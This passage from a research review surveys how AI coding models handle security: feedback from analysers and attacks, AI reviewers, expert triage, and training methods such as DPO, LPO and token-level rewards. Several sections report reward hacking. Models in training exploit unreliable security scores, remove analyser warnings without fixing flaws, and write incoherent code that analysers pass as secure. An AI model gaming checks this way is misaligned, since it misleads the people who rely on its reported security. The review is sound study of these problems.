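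Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, followed the process over more rounds. They started with ten security-critical programs in C and Java in which analysers and an expert review had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o then "improved" each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of prompt, with no human intervention between rounds. The researchers checked all 400 resulting versions with analysers and by hand.

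| What the prompt asked for | Vulnerabilities over ten rounds | Of these, critical |
|---|---|---|
| More features | 158 | 29 |
| Better performance | 124 | 37 |
| "Make it better" | 67 | 14 |
| Better security | 38 | 7 |

Versions averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities after the first round and 6.2 in the last three rounds. Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. The baseline for that increase must be early generated versions, because a percentage rise from zero is undefined.

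The model introduced flaws even when asked to improve security. It replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own, added layers of encryption that didn't fit together, and used outdated methods. In one run where it was asked to improve performance, it removed the bounds checks from a memory function in the first round, and by the tenth it was writing pointer arithmetic that risked a buffer overflow.

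The design makes decline very likely, though. Code that starts without vulnerabilities can't improve on that measure, and every round of new features adds code that could contain a flaw. A human programmer who added ten rounds of features would probably introduce some flaws too, but the experiment didn't include human programmers for comparison. Shukla and colleagues conclude that a human should validate the code between rounds. This is sensible advice, but none of their runs included that step, so the experiment didn't measure how much it would help.

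Newer models don't always make code worse when they revise it. Lunghi and colleagues tested self-criticism without an analyser, among other methods. On RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks, it raised the share of programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash that both worked and were secure from 52.5% to 63.5%. On two other benchmarks it changed almost nothing. With Qwen2.5-72B, an older open-weight model, the share on RiskyPy fell from 34.7% to 25.6%. The success of self-correction seems to depend on whether the model can recognise the flaw.

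### Alarms as feedback

An analyser can give a model more definite feedback than the model's own judgement. Surikov compared two feedback methods with four Claude models. In the first, a separate language model reviewed the draft, and the writing model received the review findings with background on real attacks. The number of CodeQL and Bandit findings fell by 42% on average. In the second, the writing model also received the initial CodeQL and Bandit findings, and the number fell by 57%.

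The same two analysers, CodeQL and Bandit, supplied the findings for the repairs and judged the results, so a model shown exactly which lines were flagged could remove the warnings without fixing the vulnerabilities. The evaluation was also based only on the number of findings, so a repair that broke the program could count as a success. The first figure is therefore more informative, because the model hadn't seen the analysers' findings when it wrote the code, though the figure still leaves out anything the two tools can't detect.

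Lunghi and colleagues avoided this circularity by judging the programs with separate security tests, live attacks or a language model whose verdicts they had compared with the two experts' labels. They also intervened earlier, using a method they call Steering, in which software runs Semgrep after each line the model completes, provided the code so far is valid. When Semgrep raises an alarm, the software stops the model, deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alarm and some advice to the prompt, and lets the model continue. If the same alarm returns, the model starts writing the program again from the beginning.

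On RiskyPy, Steering raised DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's security score from 52.5% to 64.4% and used 1.7 times as many output tokens as plain generation. The best method that repeatedly repaired finished drafts reached 66.2% but used 9.8 times as many tokens as plain generation. Self-criticism without an analyser reached 63.5%, so the analyser's alarms may have done more to save tokens than to improve security. Steering also reduced the share of programs that worked from 96% to 82%.

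RiskyPy is also the most favourable setting, because its creators chose tasks on which analysers raise alarms. SecEvalPlus, another set of Python tasks, contains many weaknesses with no recognisable pattern in the code's text. Depending on the model, between 62% and 87% of the working programs written for these tasks failed a security test. The analysers flagged at most 5.6% of those insecure programs, so a model that repaired every alarm perfectly would still leave more than 94% of them uncorrected.

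Alarms can also conflict with what the task requires. BaxBench runs each web application in a container and requires it to listen on the address 0.0.0.0, so that other programs can reach it. Semgrep has a rule against using that address. The models were instructed to put the task ahead of the analyser's advice, but they removed the required address in 79 of 83 cases. With Steering, many of DeepSeek's applications no longer worked. Successful attacks on its applications fell from 32% to 22%, but the share that both worked and withstood attack also fell, from 38.9% to 28.6%.

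A person who knew how the application would run could have dismissed that alarm. This takes only modest expertise, and a team could write it down once as an exception. Somebody still has to know that the exception is safe, because the same setting might expose an internal tool to the whole network.

In all 12 comparisons on RiskyPy, the analyser-guided methods significantly increased the share of working programs without alarms from the analysers themselves. The separate judge found a significant gain in security in only two of the 12.

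### Attacks as feedback

A tool can also attack the program and show the model what happened. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* describes one such system, FALCON. An attacking model writes short scripts that call the new code with hostile input. FALCON runs them in an isolated environment and records what the program does. It then looks for crashes, applies 21 fixed rules for signs of a successful attack, and asks a language model about cases the rules leave open. If an attack worked, the coding model receives the script, the record and the reason.

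For the redirect check on the password-reset page, such a script might submit "https://example.com@evil.com" and record whether the function accepts it. If it does, a reviewer can see from the record that the check is unsafe, without having to infer this from the source code.

FALCON discards scripts that cheat, for example by replacing the function they are supposed to attack. It also distinguishes between "secure", when valid attacks failed, and "no evidence", when it had no valid attack. An expert would find that distinction useful, because a clean report from CodeQL doesn't show whether the tool examined the relevant behaviour.

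The researchers had GPT-5.4-mini repair programs over five rounds with four different kinds of feedback. They scored the programs on CWEval, a benchmark that tests function and security. None of the four kinds of feedback drew on those tests.

| Source of feedback | Gain by its own measure (percentage points) | Gain on the hidden tests (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 | 25.2 |
| CodeQL | 5.0 | 6.7 |
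| Language model reading the source code | 16.0 | 0 |
| Attacking model that also decides the correct output | 11.8 | −1.7 |

With FALCON, the share of programs that worked and were secure rose from 61.3% to 86.6%. Assessments by the language model that read the source code improved steadily, but results on the hidden tests did not. A team relying only on those assessments would have run five rounds and believed the code was safer.

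FALCON helped much less in full projects. On SusVibes, the share of GPT-5.4's solutions that passed the security criteria rose from 20.3% to 25.3%, averaged over three agents. Three other models gained between three and five points. The gains were probably smaller because the attacking model has to find the right attack, which is harder in a large program, and it has no better access to a company's unwritten rules than the model that wrote the code. An expert could help by describing what an attacker would want and leaving the scripts to FALCON, but these experiments didn't test that combination.

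### Whether feedback beats more attempts

All of these methods call the model several times, so part of their benefit might come from the extra attempts. One way to check is to compare them with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n separate drafts of the same program and software picks the one that scores best.

If a model writes a secure draft 40% of the time and four drafts are independent, the probability that at least one is secure is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. In practice the gain is smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and the software that selects a draft may choose an insecure one. Still, a repair method that uses four calls to raise the success rate from 40% to 60% may do no better than generating four drafts and selecting one.

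Kadam compared ways of improving generated code on four models, giving each method the same budget of four, eight or sixteen model calls. One method, best-of-n, generated several drafts and used software to choose between them based on analysers' findings. It matched or beat quality instructions, planning, self-criticism, a reviewing agent and retrieval in at least 13 of 16 comparisons on measures that the selection didn't use. Repair loops driven by an analyser did better than best-of-n only on the number of findings from that kind of analyser, and a language model acting as judge rated their code lower for all four models.

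Kadam then compared 66 published techniques with best-of-n on one mid-sized open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B. Some aimed at security and others at speed or readability. Measured on each technique's main target, one beat best-of-n by more than the 95% margin of error, and 22 fell below best-of-n. Chance alone would produce about two such wins. Yet 51 of the 66 improved on a single attempt, so most would have looked successful in a paper that used one attempt as its baseline.

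This is strong evidence against taking reported gains at face value, though it covers mostly short Python tasks and the direct comparison used only one model. Best-of-n sampling might also achieve some of the 25 points in the FALCON result. The researchers compared four kinds of feedback fairly, giving each the same five rounds, but they didn't include best-of-n.

Studies of expert feedback, like those of automated feedback, should measure how often a model's second draft is secure without any comment on the first. This baseline matters more for experts than for software because ten minutes of an expert's time usually costs far more than another call to the model.

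Best-of-n has its own weakness, because analysers that can't detect a flaw give no basis for selecting a draft without it. Few studies in this field compare automated checks with human judgement. Of the 628 studies in Kadam's review, 17% used any human evaluation, and the share was 9% among those on feedback from tools. In one study that used human evaluation, of a system called CORE, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL.

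### AI reviewers as a substitute

A language model could also review code in the expert's place, but one did poorly in an early test. Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, submitted deliberately vulnerable code to GitHub Copilot's review feature, then in public preview. Their seven datasets contained hundreds of documented vulnerabilities, but Copilot made fewer than 20 comments, most of them about spelling or style.

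One of the datasets was WebGoat, a training application full of well-known security flaws. Copilot reviewed 1,011 of its files and made one comment, about a typing error. It reviewed 878 files of a vulnerable version of Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, and made no comments. On another project, Copilot made no comments in its first review and seven when Amro and Alalfi asked for a second. A few of the seven concerned security.

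Few developers would put a thousand files into one pull request, so the largest cases may understate what Copilot could do. But it also missed the flaw in a short SQL injection example, where it reviewed four files and corrected only the spelling. The product was new in early 2025, so its failures then are weak evidence about review products in October 2026.

More recent models do better but still have trouble when they only read the code. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* reports that GPT-5.2 judged security correctly in 61% of cases from source code and in 88% from records of the program running. To judge source code, a model has to imagine everything the program might do with any input, whereas with a record it only has to decide whether one thing the program did was a violation. A team that wants an AI reviewer would probably gain more from letting it run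 the code than from giving it more elaborate instructions.

There is also some evidence in favour of AI reviewers. Lunghi and colleagues used a version of GPT-5.1 as a judge, and it agreed with their two experts on 74% and 72% of the 50 programs. The experts agreed with each other on 66%, so by this measure the model matched each expert about as well as the other expert did. When the experts agreed, the model gave the same answer 85% of the time.

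This weakens the argument that a single human reader is always the safer choice, but it doesn't make the model's verdicts correct. The experts may have been wrong too, and the model may miss different flaws. A human reviewer has a clearer advantage when the decision depends on facts outside the code, such as which addresses a shop's website should be allowed to redirect to.

### Code that passes its tests

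METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four open-source maintainers to judge code that had already passed automated tests. Its study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), covers 296 pull requests that five models wrote for three open-source Python projects. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems that uses a project's tests to decide whether a model has solved them. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

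The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR scored the models relative to this rate, so if the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 34 ÷ 68, or 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would still not have merged about half of the changes that had passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower when based on the maintainers' decisions than when based on the tests. Maintainers rejected some changes over style and the project's conventions, and others because they broke something else or failed to solve the problem.

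The experts therefore caught functional errors as well as objecting on matters of taste. But they also rejected 32% of human changes that earlier maintainers had accepted, which fits the disagreement between Lunghi and colleagues' two experts. On average, they judged these human changes to be about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over small points.

The study wasn't about security, and its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the change after a reviewer's comments. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, and the changes were small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions.

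Newer systems pass far more of these tests. Kadam notes that the leading system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified by September 2026, and that OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark in February because models had increasingly seen its problems in training. METR's result is a good reason not to treat that 97% as the share of changes a maintainer would accept.

### Sending only uncertain code to an expert

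If tools miss flaws and experts are expensive, a natural compromise is to let the model handle the cases it is sure about. Farr, Talty and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-in-the-Loop Systems with Cross-Domain and In-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, simulated this with GPT-4o and 1,096 functions, about 10% of them vulnerable. The model answered "yes" or "no" to whether a function was vulnerable, and the system measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers:

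confidence = | log P(most likely answer) − log P(second most likely answer) |

If the model gives "no" a probability of 98% and "yes" 2%, the confidence is 3.9 with natural logarithms. At 55% and 45%, it is 0.2. When confidence is high, the system quarantines code the model classifies as vulnerable and clears code it classifies as safe. It sends all other code to an expert.

Farr and colleagues compared this with giving the expert a random selection. They scored both with F1, which combines precision and recall in a number from 0 to 1. In one version they gave the model no examples, and in another they first gave it ten labelled functions, five vulnerable and five safe.

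| Share the expert reads | No examples, random selection | No examples, least certain first | Ten examples, random selection | Ten examples, least certain first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 25% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| 75% | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

When the model was given examples, letting it choose the cases for expert review made better use of the expert's time than choosing them at random. Without examples, its choices were no better than random, because its confidence was almost unrelated to whether it was right. A team would have to test this on its own code before relying on it, and GPT-4o's scores don't show how a current model would perform.

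The simulation also assumed that the expert was always right, so the scores are an upper limit. Even when this perfect expert read the least certain half of the code, the score was only 0.77, and every remaining mistake was in the half the model was more confident about.

GPT-4o frequently presented its redirect check as secure. If it were equally sure when asked whether the code was vulnerable, the system would clear the code without showing it to the expert, and the flaw would get through however skilled or careful that expert was.

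Using the analysers to choose which programs an expert reviews has the same problem. In Firouzi and Ghafari's audit, about 595 programs triggered no alarm from either CodeQL or Semgrep, and about 177 of those were vulnerable. An expert who reviewed only the programs with an alarm would read 485 programs and see none of those 177.

A team can reduce this risk by also giving the expert a random sample of the code the system has cleared. If 3% of the cleared programs were vulnerable, a random sample of 100 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. Most of the flaws would fall outside the sample, but if the expert recognised even one, the team would learn that its system was clearing vulnerable code and could tighten the threshold for skipping review.

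## Training experiments with expert feedback

When a team finds flaws that its checks missed, it can repair the affected programs one at a time. It can also use an expert's corrections to train the model to avoid those flaws.

### From a judgement to new weights

A language model writes a program one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the model's weights to make some tokens more probable and others less. A number called the loss measures how far the model is from the target.

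Suppose an expert rejects the loose redirect check on the password-reset page. The expert could write a correct version, and the team could fine-tune the model on the request and the expert's program:

loss = −log P(expert's program | request)

The loss falls as the expert's program becomes more probable.

Writing whole programs is slow, so the expert might write only a criticism, such as "compare the host name". A model then corrects the program, and if the correction passes a check, the team trains on it with the same loss.

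The expert could also just pick the safer of two drafts, which takes the least effort. Preference training uses both drafts, so the model learns what to avoid as well as what to write. But the ranking doesn't include the expert's reason, so if the safer drafts also tend to be longer, the model may learn to write long programs.

The software for all three routes works equally well whether the judgement comes from a hired programmer, an analyser or another model. Most researchers have used one of these sources because they are cheaper than security experts.

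### Examples written by experts

The most direct test of expert material comes from a master's thesis, *Python Code Verification and Improvement Using Large Language Models*. Lee (2025) fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o, one of them on secure programs that experts had written for LLMSecEval, a benchmark of 150 prompts likely to produce code with common weaknesses. The other was trained on GPT-4o's own answers to the same prompts, after a system called CodeEnhancer had repaired them. CodeEnhancer checks syntax with Pylint and security with Bandit, uses GPT-4o to check whether the code matches its description, and sends any problems back to the model.

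Lee then compared both copies with the original GPT-4o, averaging the results of five runs. Lee counted a program as vulnerable if Bandit flagged it. The columns for failed programs show the share that still failed to do the task after up to five rounds of repair.

| Model | Vulnerable first drafts, LLMSecEval | Vulnerable first drafts, SecurityEval | Failed programs, LLMSecEval | Failed programs, SecurityEval |
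|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 43.6% | 61.2% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Trained on expert examples | 54.7% | 34.1% | 78.9% | 78.0% |
| Trained on CodeEnhancer's output | 18.4% | 35.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The LLMSecEval results are hard to interpret because both copies had trained on those prompts. SecurityEval, a separate set of 121 prompts, is a fairer test. The two copies produced about the same share of vulnerable first drafts on it, but the copy trained on expert examples usually failed to do the task. Its 34% vulnerability rate is probably too low, since an unfinished program has fewer places for a flaw.

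Almost all of the security improvement on SecurityEval came from a drop in code injection. Bandit's code-injection findings fell from about 44 to fewer than two with either training set, while the total for all other types of weakness hardly changed. Both copies seem to have learned to avoid code injection rather than to write secure code in general.

The expert examples did poorly, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of expertise. The experts had made their examples by correcting the output of code-davinci-002, a much older model. Lee found that the copy trained on them tended to write incomplete code, and suggests that fine-tuning on code derived from a different model can cause such problems. Bandit also flagged some of the experts' own examples because they ran external commands through Python's subprocess module, even where they restricted which commands could run. Bandit had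 filtered the training data for the other copy and then scored both, so the comparison partly measured how closely each copy followed Bandit's rules.

A team can also collect examples from vulnerabilities that developers have already fixed. Two well-known methods, SVEN (He and Vechev, 2023) and SafeCoder (He and colleagues, 2024), train on collections of secure and insecure code. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) explains that checking such collections by hand takes expertise and money, so many researchers select fixes automatically, using security keywords and analysers. The resulting sets tend to be small and noisy, and to cover few types of weakness.

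### Criticism from hired programmers

An early experiment shows how training with written criticism works, though it didn't concern security. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, used CodeGen-Mono, an open model with 6.1 billion weights, and a benchmark of 974 short Python tasks. They selected the tasks that the model had failed in all 30 attempts.

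Annotators hired through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, chose one wrong program for each task, wrote down what was wrong with it, and corrected it with as few edits as possible. One task was to add up the three smallest positive numbers in a list, but the program added up the three smallest numbers regardless of sign. The annotator wrote that it "needs to disregard negatives and 0".

The researchers kept an example only if the corrected program passed its tests, their own check found the criticism correct, and the correction changed less than half of the program. They used 44 of the remaining 195 examples to train a copy of the model to follow criticism. They then gave the copy the annotators' criticism for 128 other tasks, and it tried to correct each program 30 times. It succeeded at least once on 78 tasks, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on one correct program from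 each.

The model's first-attempt success rate on 100 new tasks rose from 26% to 36%. The model received no criticism during this test, so the improvement was in its weights. Training on the annotators' own corrections gave 33%, and training on the benchmark's reference solutions gave 22%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reference solutions were less like the model's usual output and therefore harder to learn from. This explanation would also fit Lee's result with expert examples.

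Training on criticism and corrections by InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of that period, gave only 19% to 25%. In a sample of 50 comments from each source, human comments addressed 1.8 bugs on average and InstructGPT's addressed 1.1. Some of InstructGPT's comments were irrelevant or just praised the faulty code. But because InstructGPT also wrote the corrections used in training, its criticism alone may not explain the lower training results. Chen and colleagues expected the gap between human and model criticism to narrow as models improved.

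The method has a limitation that matters for security. In the researchers' formal account, training aims at an ideal model that gives each program a probability in proportion to its reward:

P(program | task) ∝ exp(β × reward)

The reward is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. With an illustrative β of 3, a passing program would be about 20 times as probable as a failing one. A redirect check that works for ordinary addresses but lets evil.com through would get the full reward unless a test covered that case. Training on security criticism would therefore require security tests, or a person's judgment, to establish which corrections are good enough.

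### A model that helps people criticise

People often miss bugs when they judge code, and their mistakes can enter the training data. OpenAI tried to reduce these mistakes with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). CriticGPT reads a request and a program, quotes passages from the program and comments on each.

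ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path started with the folder's path. CriticGPT pointed out that an attacker could get around this with a similarly named folder or a symbolic link (a file that points to another location). This is essentially the same mistake as the loose redirect check.

To train CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked for bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked their own description alongside three critiques written by models. They knew where the bug was, so they could tell fairly reliably which critiques had caught it. The researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement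 learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse in automated evaluations.

At the time of use, the system compares 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest total:

total = predicted quality + bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented or trivial ones. Raising the bonus therefore increases recall but lowers precision.

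For comparison, contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers also wrote critiques. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. Other contractors, who didn't know the source of each critique, preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors and in more than 80% on code with inserted bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker results mostly to shorter reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. They add that some people could surely beat the model.

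In another condition, contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, often deleting comments and less often adding new ones. The edited critiques were more complete than those written by people working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's, but more than those written by people working alone.

That division of labour would suit a busy security expert, who could reject false comments instead of searching for every flaw. But it would not help with a flaw that the critic misses, such as a broken business rule. The programs were short and the bugs were of all kinds, so the result may not carry over to security review of a large project.

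CriticGPT also found errors in existing training data. The researchers took ChatGPT answers that one person had rated "flawless" but in which CriticGPT flagged a problem. A second person who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers.

McAleese and colleagues did not train one code-writing model on assisted judgements and another on unassisted ones, because it would have cost too much. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but acknowledged that a critic could introduce consistent errors. The experiment is good evidence that assistance improves the judgements, but it doesn't show that a model trained on them writes safer code.

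### Learning from a ranked pair

Many companies and researchers train on rankings with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method by Rafailov and colleagues. DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training. For each answer it calculates a log-ratio:

log-ratio = log P(answer | request) in the new model − log P(answer | request) in the frozen copy

The loss for one pair is:

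loss = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of the secure answer − log-ratio of the insecure answer))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how strongly the difference counts.

For example, with the strict and the loose redirect check as the pair and β at 0.1, both log-ratios are 0 before training, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training raises the log-ratio of the strict, secure check to +2 and lowers that of the loose, insecure one to −1, the strict check becomes about 7.4 times as probable as before and the loose one about 0.37 times. The difference between the log-ratios is 3, and multiplying it by β gives 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is 0.574, the loss falls to 0.554.

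If an expert ranks the pair the wrong way round, the same formula teaches the loose check just as forcefully.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 would also give 0.554, but the secure answer would then be less probable than before training. The lost probability would go to unranked programs, some of which may not work. Training can therefore make a model worse at writing working code even as it improves at rejecting insecure code.

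### Training on the lines that matter

A secure program and an insecure one are often almost identical. In the redirect pair, a few tokens might differ out of 200, but DPO counts the whole of each answer. Hasan and colleagues argue that this weakens the signal from the tokens that matter. Their method, localized preference optimisation (LPO), compares the two programs and marks the tokens that differ. Only the marked tokens count toward the preference:

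Δ = β × (log P(marked secure tokens) ÷ length of secure answer − log P(marked insecure tokens) ÷ length of insecure answer)

loss = −log σ(Δ − γ) − α × log P(unmarked tokens of the secure answer)

The constant γ is the margin by which the secure tokens should outscore the insecure ones. The last term rewards the model for assigning high probability to the rest of the secure program, which protects its ability to write working code. LPO does not need a frozen copy of the model.

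Hasan and colleagues used GPT-4o's judgements to build DiSCo, a dataset of 9,987 examples covering 431 CWE types. They combined 534 descriptions of security issues, taken from the CWE website and the manuals of CodeQL and Bandit, with 75 Python libraries that often cause security problems. For each combination, GPT-4o wrote a task, an insecure program, a secure program and an explanation. CodeQL and Bandit found issues in 37.4% of the supposedly secure programs, and one round of revision by GPT-4o reduced the share to 12.7%. Two more rounds reduced it to 9.4% but made the code needlessly complicated, and a model trained on that code did slightly worse.

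The table gives the results for StarCoder2, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters. The researchers counted a program as insecure if CodeQL or Bandit reported any issue, and measured coding ability on separate tasks.

| Training of StarCoder2 | Insecure programs, SecurityEval | Coding tasks solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| SafeCoder | 49.8% | 42.1% |
| Fine-tuning on DiSCo's secure programs | 31.6% | 38.2% |
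| DPO on DiSCo | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| LPO on DiSCo | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| LPO without the term that protects other tokens | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| LPO without the security explanations | 12.2% | 18.8% |

DPO added nothing to ordinary fine-tuning here, so the insecure half of each pair helped only when training concentrated on how it differed from the secure half. The protective term was also necessary, because without it the model solved fewer coding tasks than before any training, although it triggered even fewer alarms. Hasan and colleagues observed that models trained without the term could produce incoherent code that the analysers classified as secure.

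Results were less favourable with Mistral-7B, another open-weight model, than with StarCoder2. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on DiSCo raised the share of coding tasks it solved from 27.4% to 37.1%. LPO then reduced the share of insecure programs to 14.7%, but it also reduced the share of tasks solved to 28.7%, which reversed most of the gain from fine-tuning.

LPO also helped with unseen types of weakness. The researchers removed from DiSCo every CWE type that appears in SecurityEval or LLMSecEval and trained StarCoder2 again. The model wrote insecure programs for 16.6% of SecurityEval, compared with 11.4% after training on the full set and 56.3% without this training, so it kept almost nine tenths of the improvement. This is encouraging, but CWE types overlap, so a model can learn about an "unseen" weakness from a closely related one. StarCoder2 might also have learned to avoid functions that analysers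 flag.

The second explanation is hard to rule out because CodeQL and Bandit both filtered the training data and scored the results. Hasan and colleagues report that StarCoder2 with LPO triggered alarms in 11.4% of programs, compared with 46.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Claude solved 92.3% of the coding tasks, while StarCoder2 solved only 38.9%. It would be better to compare the share of programs that both work and resist attack.

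### Rewards for single tokens

Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) use that combined measure in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*. They also focus on small parts of a program, but with reinforcement learning instead of pairs. After the model writes a program, a second model, the teacher, marks the tokens that implement a defence and decides whether the program contains a vulnerability. Each token then receives:

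reward = ordinary reward + α (if the teacher marked the token) + penalty ÷ number of tokens (if the program is vulnerable)

The penalty is a negative number that depends on the number and severity of the vulnerabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a 200-token program gets a penalty of −2 and α is 0.1. Every token loses 0.01, but the tokens that compare the host name each gain 0.1. Training can therefore reinforce the host comparison even though something else in the program was wrong.

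With these values, a vulnerable program with 25 marked tokens would get a positive security reward (25 × 0.1 − 2 = 0.5). A team using this method would need to choose the constants so that the model couldn't gain reward by adding harmless-looking defences around a real flaw.

The training data began with real vulnerable code from open-source projects. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, repaired the code, CodeQL checked the repairs, and people inspected a sample. In tests with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the full training raised the share of C and C++ programs that both worked and were secure from 28.9% to 38.5%. Fine-tuning alone raised it to 32.7%, but adding ordinary reinforcement learning, without rewards for individual tokens, lowered it to 30.8%. General coding ability did not suffer, and the score on one of two benchmarks rose from 65.9% to 69.5%.

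These differences are based on few tasks. Almost all of the C and C++ scores are multiples of 1/52, which suggests that the test had 52 tasks. If so, the total gain was five tasks, and the rewards for single tokens account for four of them.

Quan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with the two older methods. On a benchmark that scores only security, the model's score rose from 75.9% to 80.0% with DiSCo and to 87.2% with SafeCoder. But the share of its C and C++ programs that were both secure and working fell from 28.9% to 23.1% with DiSCo and to 19.2% with SafeCoder. This was a harsh test of DiSCo, which contains only Python, and the researchers were comparing rival methods with their own. Still, the security score alone would have suggested that both methods helped.

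### When the reward keeps rising

A model in training can also exploit an unreliable score. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* reports a training experiment on this problem with FALCON, the system that attacks new code. The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with different security rewards. Half of each program's total reward came from ordinary tests and half from the security reward.

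| Source of the security reward | Secure and working, 3-billion-weight model | Secure and working, 7-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Model trained to score security | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Both of these | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON's attacks | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and the static analyser | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and the scoring model | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Every model's training reward rose steadily. With the smaller model, though, results on the separate tests began to fall while the rewards from the analyser and the scoring model were still rising. Combining these two rewards did not solve the problem, but adding FALCON to either one helped considerably.

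During training, the researchers left out the language model that judges FALCON's unclear cases, because its false alarms could teach the model being trained to write overcautious code that no longer works. If FALCON found no evidence either way, the program received the full security reward, so the model being trained could still learn to write flaws that the attacks did not reach.

The same danger applies to human judgement. If reviewers consistently overlook loose redirect checks, training a model on their approval won't penalise it for writing such checks. Experts provide a more reliable training signal when they also supply a working attack.

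### How much credit experts deserve

The experiments differ greatly in who made the judgements and in how the researchers scored the result.

| Study | Source of the judgements or corrections | How the researchers scored the result |
|---|---|---|
| Lee, expert version | Experts who corrected an older model's code | Bandit, and GPT-4o for function |
| Lee, CodeEnhancer version | GPT-4o with Pylint and Bandit | Bandit, and GPT-4o for function |
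| Chen and colleagues | Hired annotators, with tests as a filter | Tests of function |
| McAleese and colleagues | Contractors with Python experience | Ratings by other contractors |
| Hasan and colleagues | GPT-4o, with CodeQL and Bandit as filters | CodeQL and Bandit, with separate tests of function |
| Quan and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 and a teacher model, with CodeQL and some manual checks | Security benchmarks, one of which also tests function |
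| *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* | Analysers, a scoring model, or attacks with fixed rules | Separate tests of function and security |

The large security gains come from experiments in which software made most of the judgements. The only version built on expert-written security examples did badly, for reasons that may have little to do with the experts' skill. Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that human criticism can be better than a model's, but their annotators were not security experts, and the model critic, InstructGPT, is far weaker than those a team could use in 2026.

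Experts still contributed indirectly, by writing the CWE entries, the analysers' rules and the 21 rules in FALCON. GPT-4o produced useful training pairs only after Hasan and colleagues gave it descriptions from such sources, because simple prompts led to easy examples of common weaknesses. An expert who writes a good rule can influence thousands of training examples, instead of the one pair affected by ranking two drafts.

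Researchers could directly measure what experts add by having security experts, ordinary developers and a strong current model correct the same insecure programs. They would then train a separate copy of the same model on each set of corrections. They would test whether the programs written by each copy work and whether they withstand attacks, including attacks on types of weakness missing from the training data. Another copy, trained on the model's own best-of-n drafts, would show how much the model can improve without any corrections.

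Cost would limit how much expert material a team could collect. Chen and colleagues paid $23 for each criticism and correction, which took 27 minutes on average. At those rates, a set of 10,000 examples like DiSCo would take 4,500 hours and cost $230,000, and security experts would charge more. But Chen and colleagues got their ten-point gain by fine-tuning on only 78 programs. A few hundred expert examples might be affordable, and they would be most useful for rules that no analyser contains, such as the payments firm's one-day block on transfers.

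## Experiments on guiding generation toward secure code

Many teams use models whose weights they cannot change, but they can put an expert's knowledge into the prompt. They can ask for secure code in general, name the danger in a particular task, retrieve a written guideline that fits it, or keep rules in a file that the coding agent reads in every session. They can also restrict what the model can write, which works even if the model does not follow the prompt.

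### One upload task with three kinds of guidance

Suppose the online shop wants customers to upload a photo of a damaged product, and a developer asks for a Python function that saves the photo and returns its web address. A careless function saves it under the name the customer's browser sends. An attacker could send a name such as "../../config.py" and overwrite part of the website, or upload a program instead of a photo. The table shows what an expert might add to the request.

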